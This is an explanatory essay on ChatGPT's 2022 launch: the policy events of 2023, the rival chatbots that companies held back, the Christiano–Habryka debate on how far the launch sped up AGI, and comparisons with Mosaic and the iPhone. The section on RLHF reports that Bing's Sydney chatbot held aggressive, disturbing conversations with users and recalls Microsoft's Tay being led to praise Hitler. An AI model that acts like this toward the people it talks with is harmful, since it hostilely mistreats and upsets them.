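Governments were working on AI rules before ChatGPT. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021. The proposal mainly regulated particular uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. EU member states had drafted such rules by the time ChatGPT came out, and their ministers adopted the draft as a negotiating position on 6 December 2022, six days after the launch.

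Several major policy events followed in 2023.

| Event | Date | Weeks after ChatGPT | Weeks after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter calling for a pause | 22 March | 16 | 1 |
| US Senate hearing with Altman | 16 May | 24 | 9 |
| Statement on the risk of extinction | 30 May | 26 | 11 |
| AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park | 1–2 November | 48 | 33 |
| Political agreement on the EU's AI Act | 9 December | 53 | 39 |

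The pause letter, organized by the Future of Life Institute, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the leading laboratories did not pause. The letter's date and threshold connect it more closely to GPT-4 than to ChatGPT.

Senator Richard Blumenthal opened the Senate hearing with a recording in which software imitated his voice, reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. Altman told the senators that the government should consider licensing the most powerful models, but Congress passed no general AI law in the next two years.

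The May statement said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. VentureBeat directly linked the headlines about it to ChatGPT's popularity. That popularity probably explains the large audience for the warning better than it explains the signers' concern, since they had known about the technology for years.

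Regulators could act faster when they already had the necessary powers. Italy's privacy authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 under existing data protection law and lifted the block about a month later.

Britain announced the Bletchley summit in June 2023. In November, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there on the risks of advanced AI. The summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report*.

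The final AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to document them, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. A model trained with more than 10^25 calculations counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its provider can show otherwise. The provider of a model in this category must also test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's launch.

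Political attention to AI jumped in 2023, but the EU had begun work on the AI Act years earlier. ChatGPT and GPT-4 made general-purpose models a much larger part of that work. Responses that needed more preparation and agreement took longer. Twitter users and investors reacted within two weeks of ChatGPT's launch and Google within about three, while the surge in chip demand became clear after six months. Capital spending took more than a year to accelerate, and the EU's new rules took more than two and a half years to apply.

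## Whether a public breakthrough was inevitable by early 2023

Google, Microsoft and Anthropic all introduced chatbots within four months of ChatGPT's launch. ChatGPT probably pushed these companies to release theirs, as AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety* points out, so their launches cannot show whether the public would soon have discovered chatbots without it. What companies had built and planned by November 2022 is better evidence.

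One precise version of the claim is that if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, some chatbot that could help with almost any written task would still have had tens of millions of users by the end of May 2023. This assumes that everything else stayed the same, including OpenAI's unreleased GPT-4 and its rivals' projects. The claim is much stronger than saying that a chatbot would have caught on eventually, because it sets a deadline, but weaker than saying that OpenAI would have made the breakthrough, because any company's chatbot counts.

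The main rivals were in very different positions when ChatGPT came out.

| Chatbot | Developer | Who could use it in late November 2022 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA, successor to Meena | Google | Very few people outside Google | Google based Bard on it in February 2023 |
| Sparrow | DeepMind, Google's sister company | DeepMind's staff | DeepMind considered a private test in 2023 |
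| Claude | Anthropic | Anthropic's staff | Anthropic released it in March 2023 |
| Sydney | Microsoft | Test users in India | Microsoft put it into Bing in February 2023 |
| BlenderBot 3 | Meta | The public | It attracted little interest |
| Galactica | Meta | Nobody, after three days online | Meta turned to other models |
| Character.AI | A start-up founded by two former Google researchers | The public | It had nearly 100 million visits a month by March 2023 |

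### The chatbots that companies held back

Google's leaders turned down a public release at least three times, according to *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Fox Business. In 2020 the team behind the chatbot Meena wanted to let some outsiders use it, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2, but executives refused, citing safety and fairness. Two of Meena's creators, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, also pressed for a public demonstration. Google tested LaMDA internally in its voice assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month. De Freitas and Shazeer left in late 2021 to found Character.AI.

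The third chance came in May 2022, when Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its annual conference. Blake Lemoine, then a Google engineer, says the company dropped the idea after his claim that LaMDA was sentient caused controversy among the staff. Executives also worried about Google's reputation and its search advertising, which brought in most of its parent company's revenue.

LaMDA was probably about as good as ChatGPT by the time of the launch, or soon after. *The race of the AI labs heats up*, published by The Economist in February 2023, compared the two with the help of a Google engineer. LaMDA solved five of ten problems from a mathematics competition, and ChatGPT solved three. On ten reading questions from an American school-leaving exam, ChatGPT got nine right and LaMDA seven. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT's mathematics, LaMDA still solved two more problems than ChatGPT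 in a second set of ten, though ChatGPT matched it on another try. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Schulman saw a bigger difference in the chatbots' purpose. He told Patel that the examples in Google's Meena and LaMDA papers showed very good conversation, but mostly for fun, with the model playing a character. They did not show a tool that could help him reorganize code. Users of Google's later tools also reported that the tools sometimes recommended nonexistent restaurants, though ChatGPT made similar mistakes.

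In October 2025 Pichai, Google's chief executive, said that in a different world the company would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". According to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*, he also said that the chatbot still had many problems and that people would not have accepted such a product from Google. His remark is some evidence that Google would have launched in the first half of 2023, but he made it three years later, while explaining a missed opportunity. Google had also changed its standards by the time it announced Bard, when it said there was so much excitement about chatbots that it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. Without that excitement, Google seems at least as likely to have refused a launch for a fourth time as to have approved one.

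DeepMind was even further from a public release. It postponed Sparrow in September 2022 over safety concerns, according to EMARKETER's *Google's DeepMind might release ChatGPT competitor Sparrow this year* (2023). The Independent (2023) reported that Sparrow could cite sources, which ChatGPT could not. Yet even after ChatGPT became famous, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, spoke only of a possible private test later in 2023, which would not have brought in tens of millions of people by May.

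Anthropic had a finished chatbot months before ChatGPT's launch but held it back. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* dates the first version of Claude to the spring of 2022, while Perrigo, in *Inside Anthropic*, says its training ended that summer. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, feared that releasing it would start a race to build more powerful and possibly dangerous systems. Perrigo estimates that the decision cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

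Amodei said in 2026 that "probably the world gained a few months" from Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude, NDTV reported. If he is right, the public breakthrough could have come before ChatGPT. But he also said that Anthropic felt free to release Claude only once another company had started the race. Without ChatGPT, Anthropic would presumably have kept waiting for another company to go first, so Claude is weak evidence for the claim about spring 2023.

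Worries about rogue chatbots and legal trouble had slowed the large companies until ChatGPT's launch, according to the New York Times, which interviewed more than 80 executives and researchers about the year that followed. New Savanna's *Cage match in valley 2 Google suits up* (2023) quotes this conclusion. Apple also had a technical problem. Siri looked up requests in a huge list of keywords, and some new features required engineers to rebuild the whole database, according to *How AI Kingpins Lost the Chatbot War*.

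### The chatbots that people could already try

BlenderBot 3 is the clearest counterexample to the idea that any public chatbot would have taken off. Meta released it a few months before ChatGPT, and it flopped. Galactica, which specialized in scientific text, lasted three days. These failures made some OpenAI employees doubt that ChatGPT would succeed, according to a New York Times column by Kevin Roose reprinted in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Picciano, 2023). But ChatGPT was much more useful than either. The failures show that a chatbot had to be good to attract a large audience, and several of the unreleased ones probably were.

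Character.AI, whose users talk to chatbots that imitate celebrities, historical figures or invented characters, did attract an audience. Visits lasted 26.5 minutes on average, compared with 7.4 for ChatGPT, according to Similarweb's *Character.AI Leads AI Tools and Toys Gaining in the Wake of ChatGPT*. Axios' *Character.ai bets on making AI chat fun* (2023) reported that the company raised $150 million in March 2023, when it had fewer than 30 employees. The site was then getting nearly 100 million visits a month, four times as many as two months earlier, according to Mammoth Times' *OpenAI's Palo Alto chatbot rival Character.ai scores $150M at a $1B valuation* (2023).

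ChatGPT's figures allow a rough conversion from visits to users. It had 616 million visits in January 2023 and between 30 and 100 million users, or about 6 to 20 visits per user. At the same rate, Character.AI's 100 million visits would mean roughly 5 to 16 million users. If the site had kept doubling every month, it would have had at least 20 million users by the end of May.

But much of that growth probably depended on ChatGPT, which was making chatbots famous at the time. The fourfold rise implies about 25 million visits in January. Similarweb estimates that traffic had more than doubled since December, so December had about 11 million visits, from at most two million users. Character.AI was also built for role-play, so even a huge audience would not quite have satisfied the claim.

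### What OpenAI and Microsoft were about to release

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI then spent months testing and improving it. Schulman said that the first fine-tuned versions occasionally gave amazing answers, but also made up a lot and sometimes produced "pretty unhinged outputs". By November the model was nearly ready. Three people with knowledge of the company told The New York Times that OpenAI planned to release it in early 2023, along with a few chatbots for people to try it.

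That plan is the best evidence for the claim, because OpenAI made it before anyone knew how popular ChatGPT would be. But if a GPT-4 chatbot had launched on 14 March 2023, the day GPT-4 came out, and had grown as fast as ChatGPT did by the lower estimate, it would have reached 30 million users in the middle of May, only two weeks before the deadline, so a one-month delay would have made it miss.

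A chatbot that launched with GPT-4 might have grown more slowly than ChatGPT did. When GPT-4 came out, OpenAI offered it in ChatGPT only to people who paid $20 a month for a Plus subscription. Without a free chatbot on an older, cheaper model, the company might have charged for GPT-4 from the start or used a waiting list, as it had with DALL·E 2. But GPT-4 was considerably better than the model ChatGPT launched with, and its answers might have spread even faster on social media.

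The journalist Karen Hao reports that OpenAI hurried to launch in November because of a rumor about Anthropic, and that the rumor was wrong, which fits with Amodei's decision to hold Claude back. This is a good argument that the November launch was not inevitable. It is a weaker argument against the inevitability of a breakthrough by spring, because without the rumor OpenAI would presumably have kept to its earlier plan.

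Microsoft started work on Bing's chatbot well before ChatGPT's launch, although it might not have finished by February 2023 without the competition. ZDNet's *Microsoft: This is how we integrated ChatGPT-style tech into Bing search* reports that Microsoft had been testing its Sydney chatbot with users in India since late 2021. OpenAI showed Microsoft its new model in the summer of 2022, and Jordi Ribas, who worked on Bing, said this inspired the company to explore combining the model with the search engine.

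Other companies could also have built something similar on OpenAI's models. Schulman told Patel that text-davinci-003 in a chat interface would have been "decently close" to ChatGPT, though less accurate about facts and its own limitations. But at the API's price, 30 million people each using 1,000 tokens a day would have cost a developer $600,000 a day, so this approach favored companies that were already large.

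Such companies could reach a mass audience quickly. Snapchat added a chatbot called My AI in February 2023, and within two months 150 million users had sent it more than 10 billion messages, according to Contrary Research's *Character.AI*. ChatGPT's fame no doubt encouraged Snapchat to build My AI and people to try it. But the figure suggests that Google or Microsoft could have satisfied the claim within weeks of putting a good chatbot in front of their existing users.

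Image generators provide some independent evidence of public demand. DALL·E 2 already had a large audience, and Lensa, an app that makes stylized portraits from selfies, went viral around the time of ChatGPT's launch, as TIME's *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution* notes. Millions of people were evidently willing to try generative AI when it was easy to use. That makes a popular chatbot more likely, but it is little help in estimating which month one would have appeared.

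### Schulman's view with hindsight

In a December 2025 interview, Schulman said that with full hindsight, a few people could probably have reached the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019 (quoted in TeamDay's *John Schulman*). He mentioned nanoGPT, a small language-model program that one person wrote and that runs on a single machine.

The example supports a much weaker claim. nanoGPT reproduces the smallest version of GPT-2, which is far less capable than GPT-3.5. A small team in 2018 would also have lacked today's chips and today's knowledge of which data and training methods work. Schulman argued that this knowledge was what people lacked most.

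If he is right, his view supports the claim that a chatbot would have caught on eventually, because a technology that a few people can build is hard to overlook forever. It gives much weaker support to the claim about spring 2023. If people could have built such a model four years earlier and nobody did, the timing depended on when somebody had the right ideas and enough confidence in them, which could have happened earlier or later.

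By the autumn of 2022, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had capable chatbots. LeCun told The Economist that nobody was ahead of anybody else "by more than two to six months". A company six months behind OpenAI in November would have caught up at the end of May, too late to win tens of millions of users by the end of spring. A company two months behind would have had four months to win them. A breakthrough by then therefore depended less on laboratories' technical ability than on their willingness to release a chatbot.

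### The Christiano–Habryka debate

In early 2023 Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka debated online how much the launch had sped up AI research. Christiano had led OpenAI's early work on RLHF, and Habryka runs the forum LessWrong. Habryka thought ChatGPT's effect on AI was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment, mainly because it had started a race between Google and Microsoft.

Christiano thought this was far too high. In his view, ChatGPT made such an impression because people had underestimated what language models could already do, and they would have found out sooner or later, probably when GPT-4 came out. He also thought Habryka was crediting one product with changes that had many causes, such as GPT-3, Microsoft's willingness to invest and the decisions of Google's leaders. He suggested it would be more reasonable to ask how much money the launch had brought forward, and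 by how long.

Habryka defended the figure with a rough calculation. He guessed that companies would invest $200–500 billion in AI in 2023, including large technology companies' internal spending. He assumed that this total could vary by about half from year to year, and that about half of that variation depended on how well particular products did.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
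| Total AI investment in 2023 | $200 billion | $500 billion |
| Variation from year to year (half of the total) | $100 billion | $250 billion |
| Variation that depends on products (half of that) | $50 billion | $125 billion |
| $10 billion as a share of product-related variation | 20% | 8% |
| $10 billion as a share of the total | 5% | 2% |

Christiano found it plausible that the most successful AI product in years accounted for 8–20% of the product-related variation. He had not realized how broadly Habryka was defining AI investment, and once he saw the totals, he was happy to accept an increase of 2–5%.

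Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about what this meant for when AGI (artificial general intelligence), AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work, would arrive. Christiano guessed that 2–5% more investment would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He estimated that ChatGPT's launch brought AGI forward by one to four weeks overall, while Habryka estimated eight to sixteen.

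Most of the gap between Christiano's and Habryka's estimates comes from the extra weight Habryka gave to the money ChatGPT attracted. An extra 2–5% of one year's investment equals about one to two and a half weeks of spending. If money advanced research in direct proportion, AGI would arrive that much sooner, which is close to Christiano's guess. Habryka thought this money was more likely than other AI spending to go directly towards AGI, so he counted it three to five times as much, which gives a range of about 3 to 13 weeks. He also added some time for the small chance that the race between Google and Microsoft would make a very large difference.

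Another participant in the discussion doubted the totals. He calculated that if four large companies each invested $50 billion, the money would pay for about 55,000 people per company at typical salaries and equipment costs, but each company had only 100,000 to 200,000 employees in total. He guessed that the large companies would spend about $50 billion combined. Habryka's upper estimate was probably too high, since the largest data-center operators' capital spending for all purposes was $154 billion in 2023. But a lower total makes ChatGPT's share larger. If companies invested $100 billion in AI that year, $10 billion would be 10% of the total, or about five weeks of spending.

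Funding for generative AI start-ups, at least, rose by more than $10 billion. They raised $2.7 billion in 110 deals in 2022, according to The Economist, and nearly $22 billion in 2023, according to CB Insights. GPT-4 and deals already under discussion account for part of the increase, and the two totals may not cover the same companies. Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50% after reading that UBS put its monthly users at 100 million, a figure that may have been far too high.

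Nobody can directly check Christiano's or Habryka's estimate, but Christiano's lower range seems more plausible because GPT-4 came out only 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have caused a similar surge of interest, ChatGPT brought that surge forward by about 15 weeks. For AGI to arrive 15 weeks sooner too, nearly all the research leading to it would have to happen that much earlier. Research did not depend on public interest to that extent, since OpenAI had trained GPT-4 before the public had heard of ChatGPT. Habryka's higher figure makes more sense if GPT-4 alone would have caused much less excitement, or if the race changed how Google and Microsoft behaved for years.

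### RLHF and Bing's Sydney

Habryka and Christiano also disagreed about what had made ChatGPT possible. Habryka credited most of its success to RLHF, which he considered the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He also thought no lab had set up RLHF without help from people connected with OpenAI. If he was right, Google and Meta were further behind than the quality of their base models suggested, and a breakthrough without OpenAI was further off.

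Christiano replied that GPT-3.5 was itself much better than GPT-3 and that RLHF had improved it only modestly. He thought that a model trained to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect. In tests of the GPT-3.5 models, the largest gains came from the new base model, which supports his view. DeepMind had also trained Sparrow with reinforcement learning from people's ratings, so the method was not limited to OpenAI and its former employees.

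But tests on ordinary questions may not show how a chatbot behaves when people try to provoke it, which is what matters most to a company deciding whether to release one. Bing's chatbot seemed to offer a test of this in February 2023. Users reported aggressive and disturbing conversations, and Microsoft limited each session to five turns. People soon called this behavior "Sydney," after the chatbot's internal code name.

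Habryka saw Sydney as an example of a chatbot without RLHF, relying on guesses by the independent researcher Gwern Branwen that Microsoft had trained it mainly to imitate chat transcripts. He argued that no company could profitably sell the resulting product, and predicted that Microsoft would need RLHF to repair it. Christiano thought Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly. He pointed out that Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and early versions of LaMDA did not, even though neither had RLHF.

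Sydney could not settle the argument, because it differed from ChatGPT in too many ways. It used a newer and more powerful base model. It could also search the web, so it could find and repeat what people published about it. Microsoft had not explained how it trained the chatbot, so the claim that it lacked RLHF was a guess. That guess is also less necessary to explain Sydney's behavior, because Schulman described early GPT-4 models that sometimes produced unhinged answers even after OpenAI had fine-tuned them with the methods it used for its instruction-following models, including reinforcement learning.

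Schulman's view of RLHF falls between the two. He told Patel that an outsider who could fine-tune GPT-3.5 might have come close to ChatGPT without reinforcement learning. This would have taken several rounds in which people corrected the model's own answers, because training once on conversations that people had written would not have been enough. That is a lot of work, but a well-funded company could do it, so RLHF was unlikely to hold a determined rival back for long.

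Sydney is more useful as evidence about Microsoft's tolerance for risk. Test users in India complained in November 2022 that the chatbot was rude. Microsoft released it anyway, and other users then made almost the same complaints. But before the release, ChatGPT had shown how much a company could gain from a flawed chatbot. In 2016, Microsoft had withdrawn an earlier chatbot, Tay, after users got it to express support for Hitler. Without ChatGPT's example, Microsoft might have been more careful with Sydney.

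### How likely each version was

A general chatbot would almost certainly have reached tens of millions of people at some point. Several companies had already built good ones, OpenAI was preparing to release a better one, and apps with hundreds of millions of users could have spread any of them quickly. The chance of a chatbot reaching that many people by the end of 2023 was probably about 90%. It would have taken longer only if OpenAI had abandoned its plans for GPT-4 or delayed them for a long time, and Microsoft, Google and the start-ups had also held back their chatbots.

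Without ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the odds of a public breakthrough by the end of May 2023 would have been about even. OpenAI would probably have launched a chatbot by then, since it had planned to do so in early 2023. But a chatbot launched in March or April would have had to grow nearly as fast as ChatGPT did, and OpenAI might have charged for access or limited it. Bing raises the odds because Microsoft had started work on it in time. Google and Anthropic raise them only a little, because both were waiting for reasons that only another company's success removed.

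OpenAI's technology would very probably have been behind any breakthrough in spring 2023, though people might have first used it in Bing. Had the breakthrough come later, it would be harder to say which company would have made it, because Google had comparable technology and far more users, and only its caution kept it from being first.

All of these judgments assume that OpenAI still existed but didn't launch ChatGPT. Without OpenAI, there would have been no GPT-4 to release, and Microsoft and smaller companies couldn't have built on OpenAI's models. One informal guess from early 2023 was that the resulting delay would have been three to seven years, because few other organizations would have bet so heavily on larger language models and RLHF. Seven years seems too long, because Google had Meena in 2020 and PaLM by April 2022. But Google was reluctant to release either, so a breakthrough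 by spring 2023 would have been unlikely.

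## The Mosaic browser and the iPhone: two earlier launches

In January 2023, Kahn compared ChatGPT with the iPhone and with Netscape Navigator, a web browser from 1994. He wrote that browsers and smartphones had existed for years, but most people discovered the internet through Navigator and mobile apps through the iPhone. Navigator's developers had earlier built Mosaic, a free browser released in 1993. Mosaic is a better comparison for ChatGPT because the web was already growing very fast before Navigator came out.

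### The web before Mosaic

Tim Berners-Lee proposed the World Wide Web in 1989 at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and had a working browser by the end of 1990. Students in Helsinki released a browser called Erwise in April 1992, and a test version of ViolaWWW, from Berkeley, followed in May, according to W3C's *A Little History of the World Wide Web*. Both let people follow links with a mouse, but they ran on Unix workstations, which few people had at home.

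There was also little to read on the web. In November 1992 the web project listed 26 reasonably reliable servers, the computers that supply web pages. By January 1993 there were about 50 known servers.

Many internet users preferred Gopher, a system that the University of Minnesota had released in 1991. Gopher users chose menu items that led to documents or further menus, while the web put its links inside the documents. In *Where Have all the Gophers Gone?*, Lee argues that the early, text-based web was not obviously better. A slide from Berners-Lee's 1994 talk *The rest is history* sums up 1992 as "Gopher still preferred".

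### What Mosaic added

Marc Andreessen, a student, and Eric Bina, a programmer, wrote Mosaic at the University of Illinois's National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA). In January 1993, Andreessen asked members of a web mailing list to test it, and on 21 April he announced version 1.0, according to MacManus's *1993*.

Earlier browsers already had back buttons, bookmarks and attractive typefaces. According to a magazine article quoted in NCSA's history of the project, Mosaic was much easier to install and was the first published browser to display pictures automatically alongside the text.

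NCSA also produced versions for Windows and Macintosh computers. W3C dates them to September 1993, while the Illinois News Bureau's *NCSA Web browser ‘Mosaic’ was catalyst for Internet growth* gives December. Noncommercial users could download the program for free. It could also open Gopher menus, so people could try the web without giving up the older system.

These were modest technical advances, chosen with a large audience in mind. Andreessen read the web's discussion groups constantly, looking for features people wanted, and kept releasing new versions. Berners-Lee later wrote that Andreessen wanted as many people as possible to use the browser.

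### How fast the web grew

Matthew Gray, then at MIT, wrote a program that followed links from page to page and counted the sites it found. *Web Growth Summary* (Gray, 1996) lists these counts alongside the web's share of traffic on NSFNET, the main backbone of the internet until 1995.

| Month | Web sites found | Web's share of NSFNET traffic |
|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | 130 | 0.5% |
| December 1993 | 623 | 2.2% |
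| June 1994 | 2,738 | 6.1% |
| December 1994 | 10,022 | 16.0% |
| March 1995 | | 23.9% |
| June 1995 | 23,500 | |
| January 1996 | 100,000 | |

The number of sites doubled in less than three months during the second half of 1993, and roughly every five months by the first half of 1995. The program missed some sites, but Gray notes in *Measuring the Growth of the Web* that he ran it the same way each month until June 1995, so the trend should be more reliable than any single count. Total NSFNET traffic was nearly doubling every year, according to figures in *Traffic stats show the transition is really happening!* (Horvath, 1995), so web traffic grew even faster than the web's share of it.

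Estimates of the web's growth in 1993 vary widely. *How popular is the Web?*, part of a 1994 guide, reports that web traffic grew 187-fold between January and December. Lee cites an annual growth rate of 341,634%, or a factor of about 3,400. Traffic was so low at the start of the year that a small difference in the starting figure greatly changes the result.

Traffic is also an imperfect measure of how many people used the web. Honolulu Community College's site, which opened in May 1993, received about 23,000 requests for documents and 112,000 for graphics and other media in its first 105 days. Pictures usually take up far more data than text, so traffic could grow much faster than the number of readers. But the NSFNET figures also missed some of Mosaic's use. Berners-Lee pointed out in *Latest NSFnet trends* that they counted only the web's own protocol, although Mosaic could also fetch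 files through Gopher and other systems.

The load on the first web server, at CERN, is the clearest record of the earlier trend. It grew about tenfold a year from July 1991 to July 1994, and Berners-Lee (1996), in *The World Wide Web*, could find no date that stood out. Mosaic came out in the middle of that period. Use of the web as a whole could still have jumped, because other servers were opening and CERN's load didn't include their traffic.

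AI Impacts' method gives a rough size for the jump if we assume the whole web had been growing tenfold a year before 1993. At that rate, a 187-fold increase would take about 2.3 years. It took 11 months, so the web ended the year about 1.4 years ahead of trend. With the larger estimate, the lead is about 2.5 years. Because the web was already growing so fast, Mosaic moved it ahead by much less than AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

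### CERN's release and other possible causes

On 30 April 1993, nine days after the release of Mosaic 1.0, CERN declared that anyone could use its web technology for free. CERN's *Twenty years of a free, open web* attributes the web's rapid adoption to its simplicity and the free terms. Another CERN page, *CERN puts the World Wide Web in the public domain*, describes the declaration's effect as immediate.

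In February, by contrast, the University of Minnesota had announced that it would charge for Gopher licenses, and W3C writes that many volunteers and employees switched to the web as a result. The Computer History Museum's *Why Did the Web Win?* calls the decision a lucky break for the web. Even so, Gopher traffic grew about elevenfold in 1993, and there were 6,958 known Gopher servers in April 1994, more than twice the number of web sites Gray found two months later. Gopher traffic began to fall only after the web pulled far ahead around mid-1994.

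The web was growing before CERN's declaration. Lee puts its share of backbone traffic at 0.002% in January 1993, and W3C gives 0.1% for March. The two figures may not use the same measure, but a fiftyfold difference is too large to dismiss. Test versions of Mosaic were already circulating by March, which favors Mosaic as the cause of the early growth. But the number of known servers had nearly doubled between November and January, before the first test version could have had much effect.

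CERN's terms also applied to every browser, so they cannot explain why Mosaic became so much more popular than ViolaWWW. They probably mattered more to people deciding whether to run a server or build a business on the web. A rule change in March 1993 had made commercial use of the internet possible, and the share of web sites with addresses ending in .com rose from 1.5% that June to 50% in January 1996. Mosaic gave people an easy way to read the web, and free technology made it safer for others to publish on it. Readers and publishers attracted each other, so it is impossible to assign each cause a share of the growth.

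### Press and investors arrived later

The press largely overlooked Mosaic for most of 1993. W3C's timeline lists its first major newspaper coverage in December, nearly eight months after version 1.0, when The New York Times gave the web and Mosaic a page and a half. Stajano writes in *Success story* that even then only a small circle of insiders knew about the web, but a year later it was the most fashionable topic in popular computing magazines.

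NCSA recorded more than 5,000 downloads a month by the time of the December newspaper article. Lee cites 1,600 a day for 1994, or nearly 50,000 a month. Illinois News Bureau reports more than a million downloads within a year of the release, an average of over 80,000 a month. That is hard to reconcile with NCSA's figure unless downloads rose very sharply in early 1994 or the figures measure different things.

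Technology companies were more excited about interactive television at the time. In the oral history republished in *Netscape IPO 20-year anniversary* (Lashinsky, 2015), Andreessen recalls buying an issue of Wired while working on Mosaic and finding nothing in it about the internet. Jim Clark, the founder of the computer maker Silicon Graphics, had backed a television trial in Florida that used equipment costing $5,000 per home. When Clark and Andreessen decided to start a company in early 1994, they first wrote a business plan for online games, and turned to a new browser only after that plan failed. OpenAI similarly put its general chatbot aside for specialist ones.

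Their company, later called Netscape, sought investment that August at a valuation of about $18 million. The venture capital firm New Enterprise Associates declined because start-ups usually raised money at valuations of $2 million to $4 million. Kleiner Perkins, another venture firm, invested $5 million in September at a valuation of $21 million.

Navigator went on sale in December 1994, when the web already accounted for 16% of NSFNET traffic. Netscape's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (1995), filed the following June, assumed the company would sell shares to the public at $13 each. The Independent reported that the banks later planned to charge $14 but doubled the price to $28 the day before trading began. On 9 August 1995 the shares opened at $71 and closed at $58.25.

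Ramstad (1995), in *Netscape Gets Raves at Public Debut*, reported that the company had made only $16.6 million in sales in the first half of the year. He put its market value at $2.9 billion, but he also valued Clark's 26.5% stake at $565.8 million at the close, which implies a total of about $2.1 billion. The Independent's figure of $1.07 billion seems to be based on the offer price. If $2.1 billion is right, Netscape's value had risen a hundredfold in 11 months. This was a clear discontinuity in investment for one company, but it came more than two years after Mosaic.

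### The iPhone and its predecessors

Apple released the iPhone on 29 June 2007, 13 years after IBM began selling the Simon, a phone with a touchscreen, email and a calendar. IBM sold only about 50,000 Simons. But by early 2007, Research In Motion's BlackBerry, which had a small keyboard and was popular with office workers for email, had about eight million subscribers. Palm's Treo phones ran programs from outside developers. Phone makers sold about 120 million smartphones worldwide in 2007, and Nokia made roughly half of them.

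Multi-touch screens, which follow several fingers at once, also existed long before the iPhone. A researcher at the University of Toronto built a multi-touch device in 1982, and engineers at Bell Labs had a multi-touch screen by 1984. In 2005 Apple bought FingerWorks, a small American company that made multi-touch keyboards.

The iPhone combined this technology with a large glass screen and software designed for fingers. People could scroll by swiping, enlarge a picture by spreading two fingers, and read ordinary web pages. In other respects it was behind its competitors. It used a slower mobile network than some of them, could not copy and paste text, and at first ran no programs from outside developers. Its main advance was to make functions that other phones already had easier to use.

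Attention to the iPhone jumped months before anyone could buy one. Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, presented the phone on 9 January 2007, and Apple's shares rose about 8% that day. Crowds queued outside shops when it went on sale. Jobs had announced a target of selling ten million iPhones in 2008, about 1% of the world mobile phone market.

| Quarter | iPhones sold (millions) | What changed |
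|---|---|---|
| April–June 2007 | 0.27 | On sale for the last two days of the quarter |
| July–September 2007 | 1.12 | Price of the 8 GB model cut from $599 to $399 |
| October–December 2007 | 2.32 | First sales in Europe |
| January–March 2008 | 1.70 | |
| April–June 2008 | 0.72 | Stocks of the first model ran low |
| July–September 2008 | 6.89 | iPhone 3G and App Store |
| October–December 2008 | 4.36 | |

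Apple cut the iPhone's price in September 2007, less than ten weeks after the launch, and gave early buyers a $100 store credit after many complained. Sales doubled in the next quarter, but that quarter also included Christmas.

The biggest jump in sales came a year after the launch. In July 2008 Apple introduced the iPhone 3G, which used a faster network and cost $199 with a two-year contract in the United States, and began selling the phone in many more countries. Apple also opened the App Store, which offered programs from outside developers. The store had about 500 apps on its first day and ten million downloads in its first weekend. These changes came within days of one another, so we can't tell from the sales figures which mattered most.

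AT&T, the only American network to offer the phone, raised the monthly price of its data plan by $10. Over two years this added $240, more than the $200 buyers saved from the phone's lower price. The smaller initial payment may have attracted buyers even though the total cost did not fall.

Apple sold 3.7 million iPhones in 2007, 13.7 million in 2008, 25 million in 2009, 47 million in 2010 and 93 million in 2011. More than half of those sales came in 2011. Investors responded sooner than most buyers did. In March 2008, before the App Store opened, Kleiner Perkins announced a $100 million fund for companies making iPhone software.

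### How ChatGPT compares

Attention, use and money came in a different order for each launch. Use of the web was growing rapidly before newspapers noticed Mosaic, and the iPhone was famous before anyone could buy it. ChatGPT gained users and publicity together within days of its release.

| | Mosaic | iPhone | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide press coverage | About eight months after version 1.0 | Nearly six months before release | Within days |
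| Ten million users or sales | Within 28 months, for the web as a whole | About 15 months | Two months at most |
| Cost to a new user | Free software, but required a computer with an internet connection | At least $499 at launch, plus a contract | Free on a device most users already owned |

The estimate for the web comes from Ramstad's August 1995 report that Netscape had more than seven million customers, about 70% of all web users, which implies roughly ten million users in total. *How popular is the Web?* estimated only 250,000 to 500,000 active users in May 1994.

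Much of ChatGPT's lead reflects the technology that people already had. Apple had to manufacture a phone for every customer and did not sell its 100 millionth iPhone until early 2011. Mosaic cost nothing to copy, but in 1993 most homes had no internet connection. OpenAI only had to offer a website to people who were already online, though it needed enough computers to answer them. NCSA had a smaller version of this problem with Mosaic. "We couldn't keep the server up to hand this code out fast enough," one of its managers told the Illinois News Bureau.

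ChatGPT had a much larger potential audience than Mosaic did. A market-research firm cited in Netscape's registration statement estimated that 38 million people used the internet at the end of 1994, most of them mainly for email and discussion groups. The lower estimate of ChatGPT's audience after two months, 30 million, is nearly 80% of that total but less than 1% of the about five billion people online in 2022.

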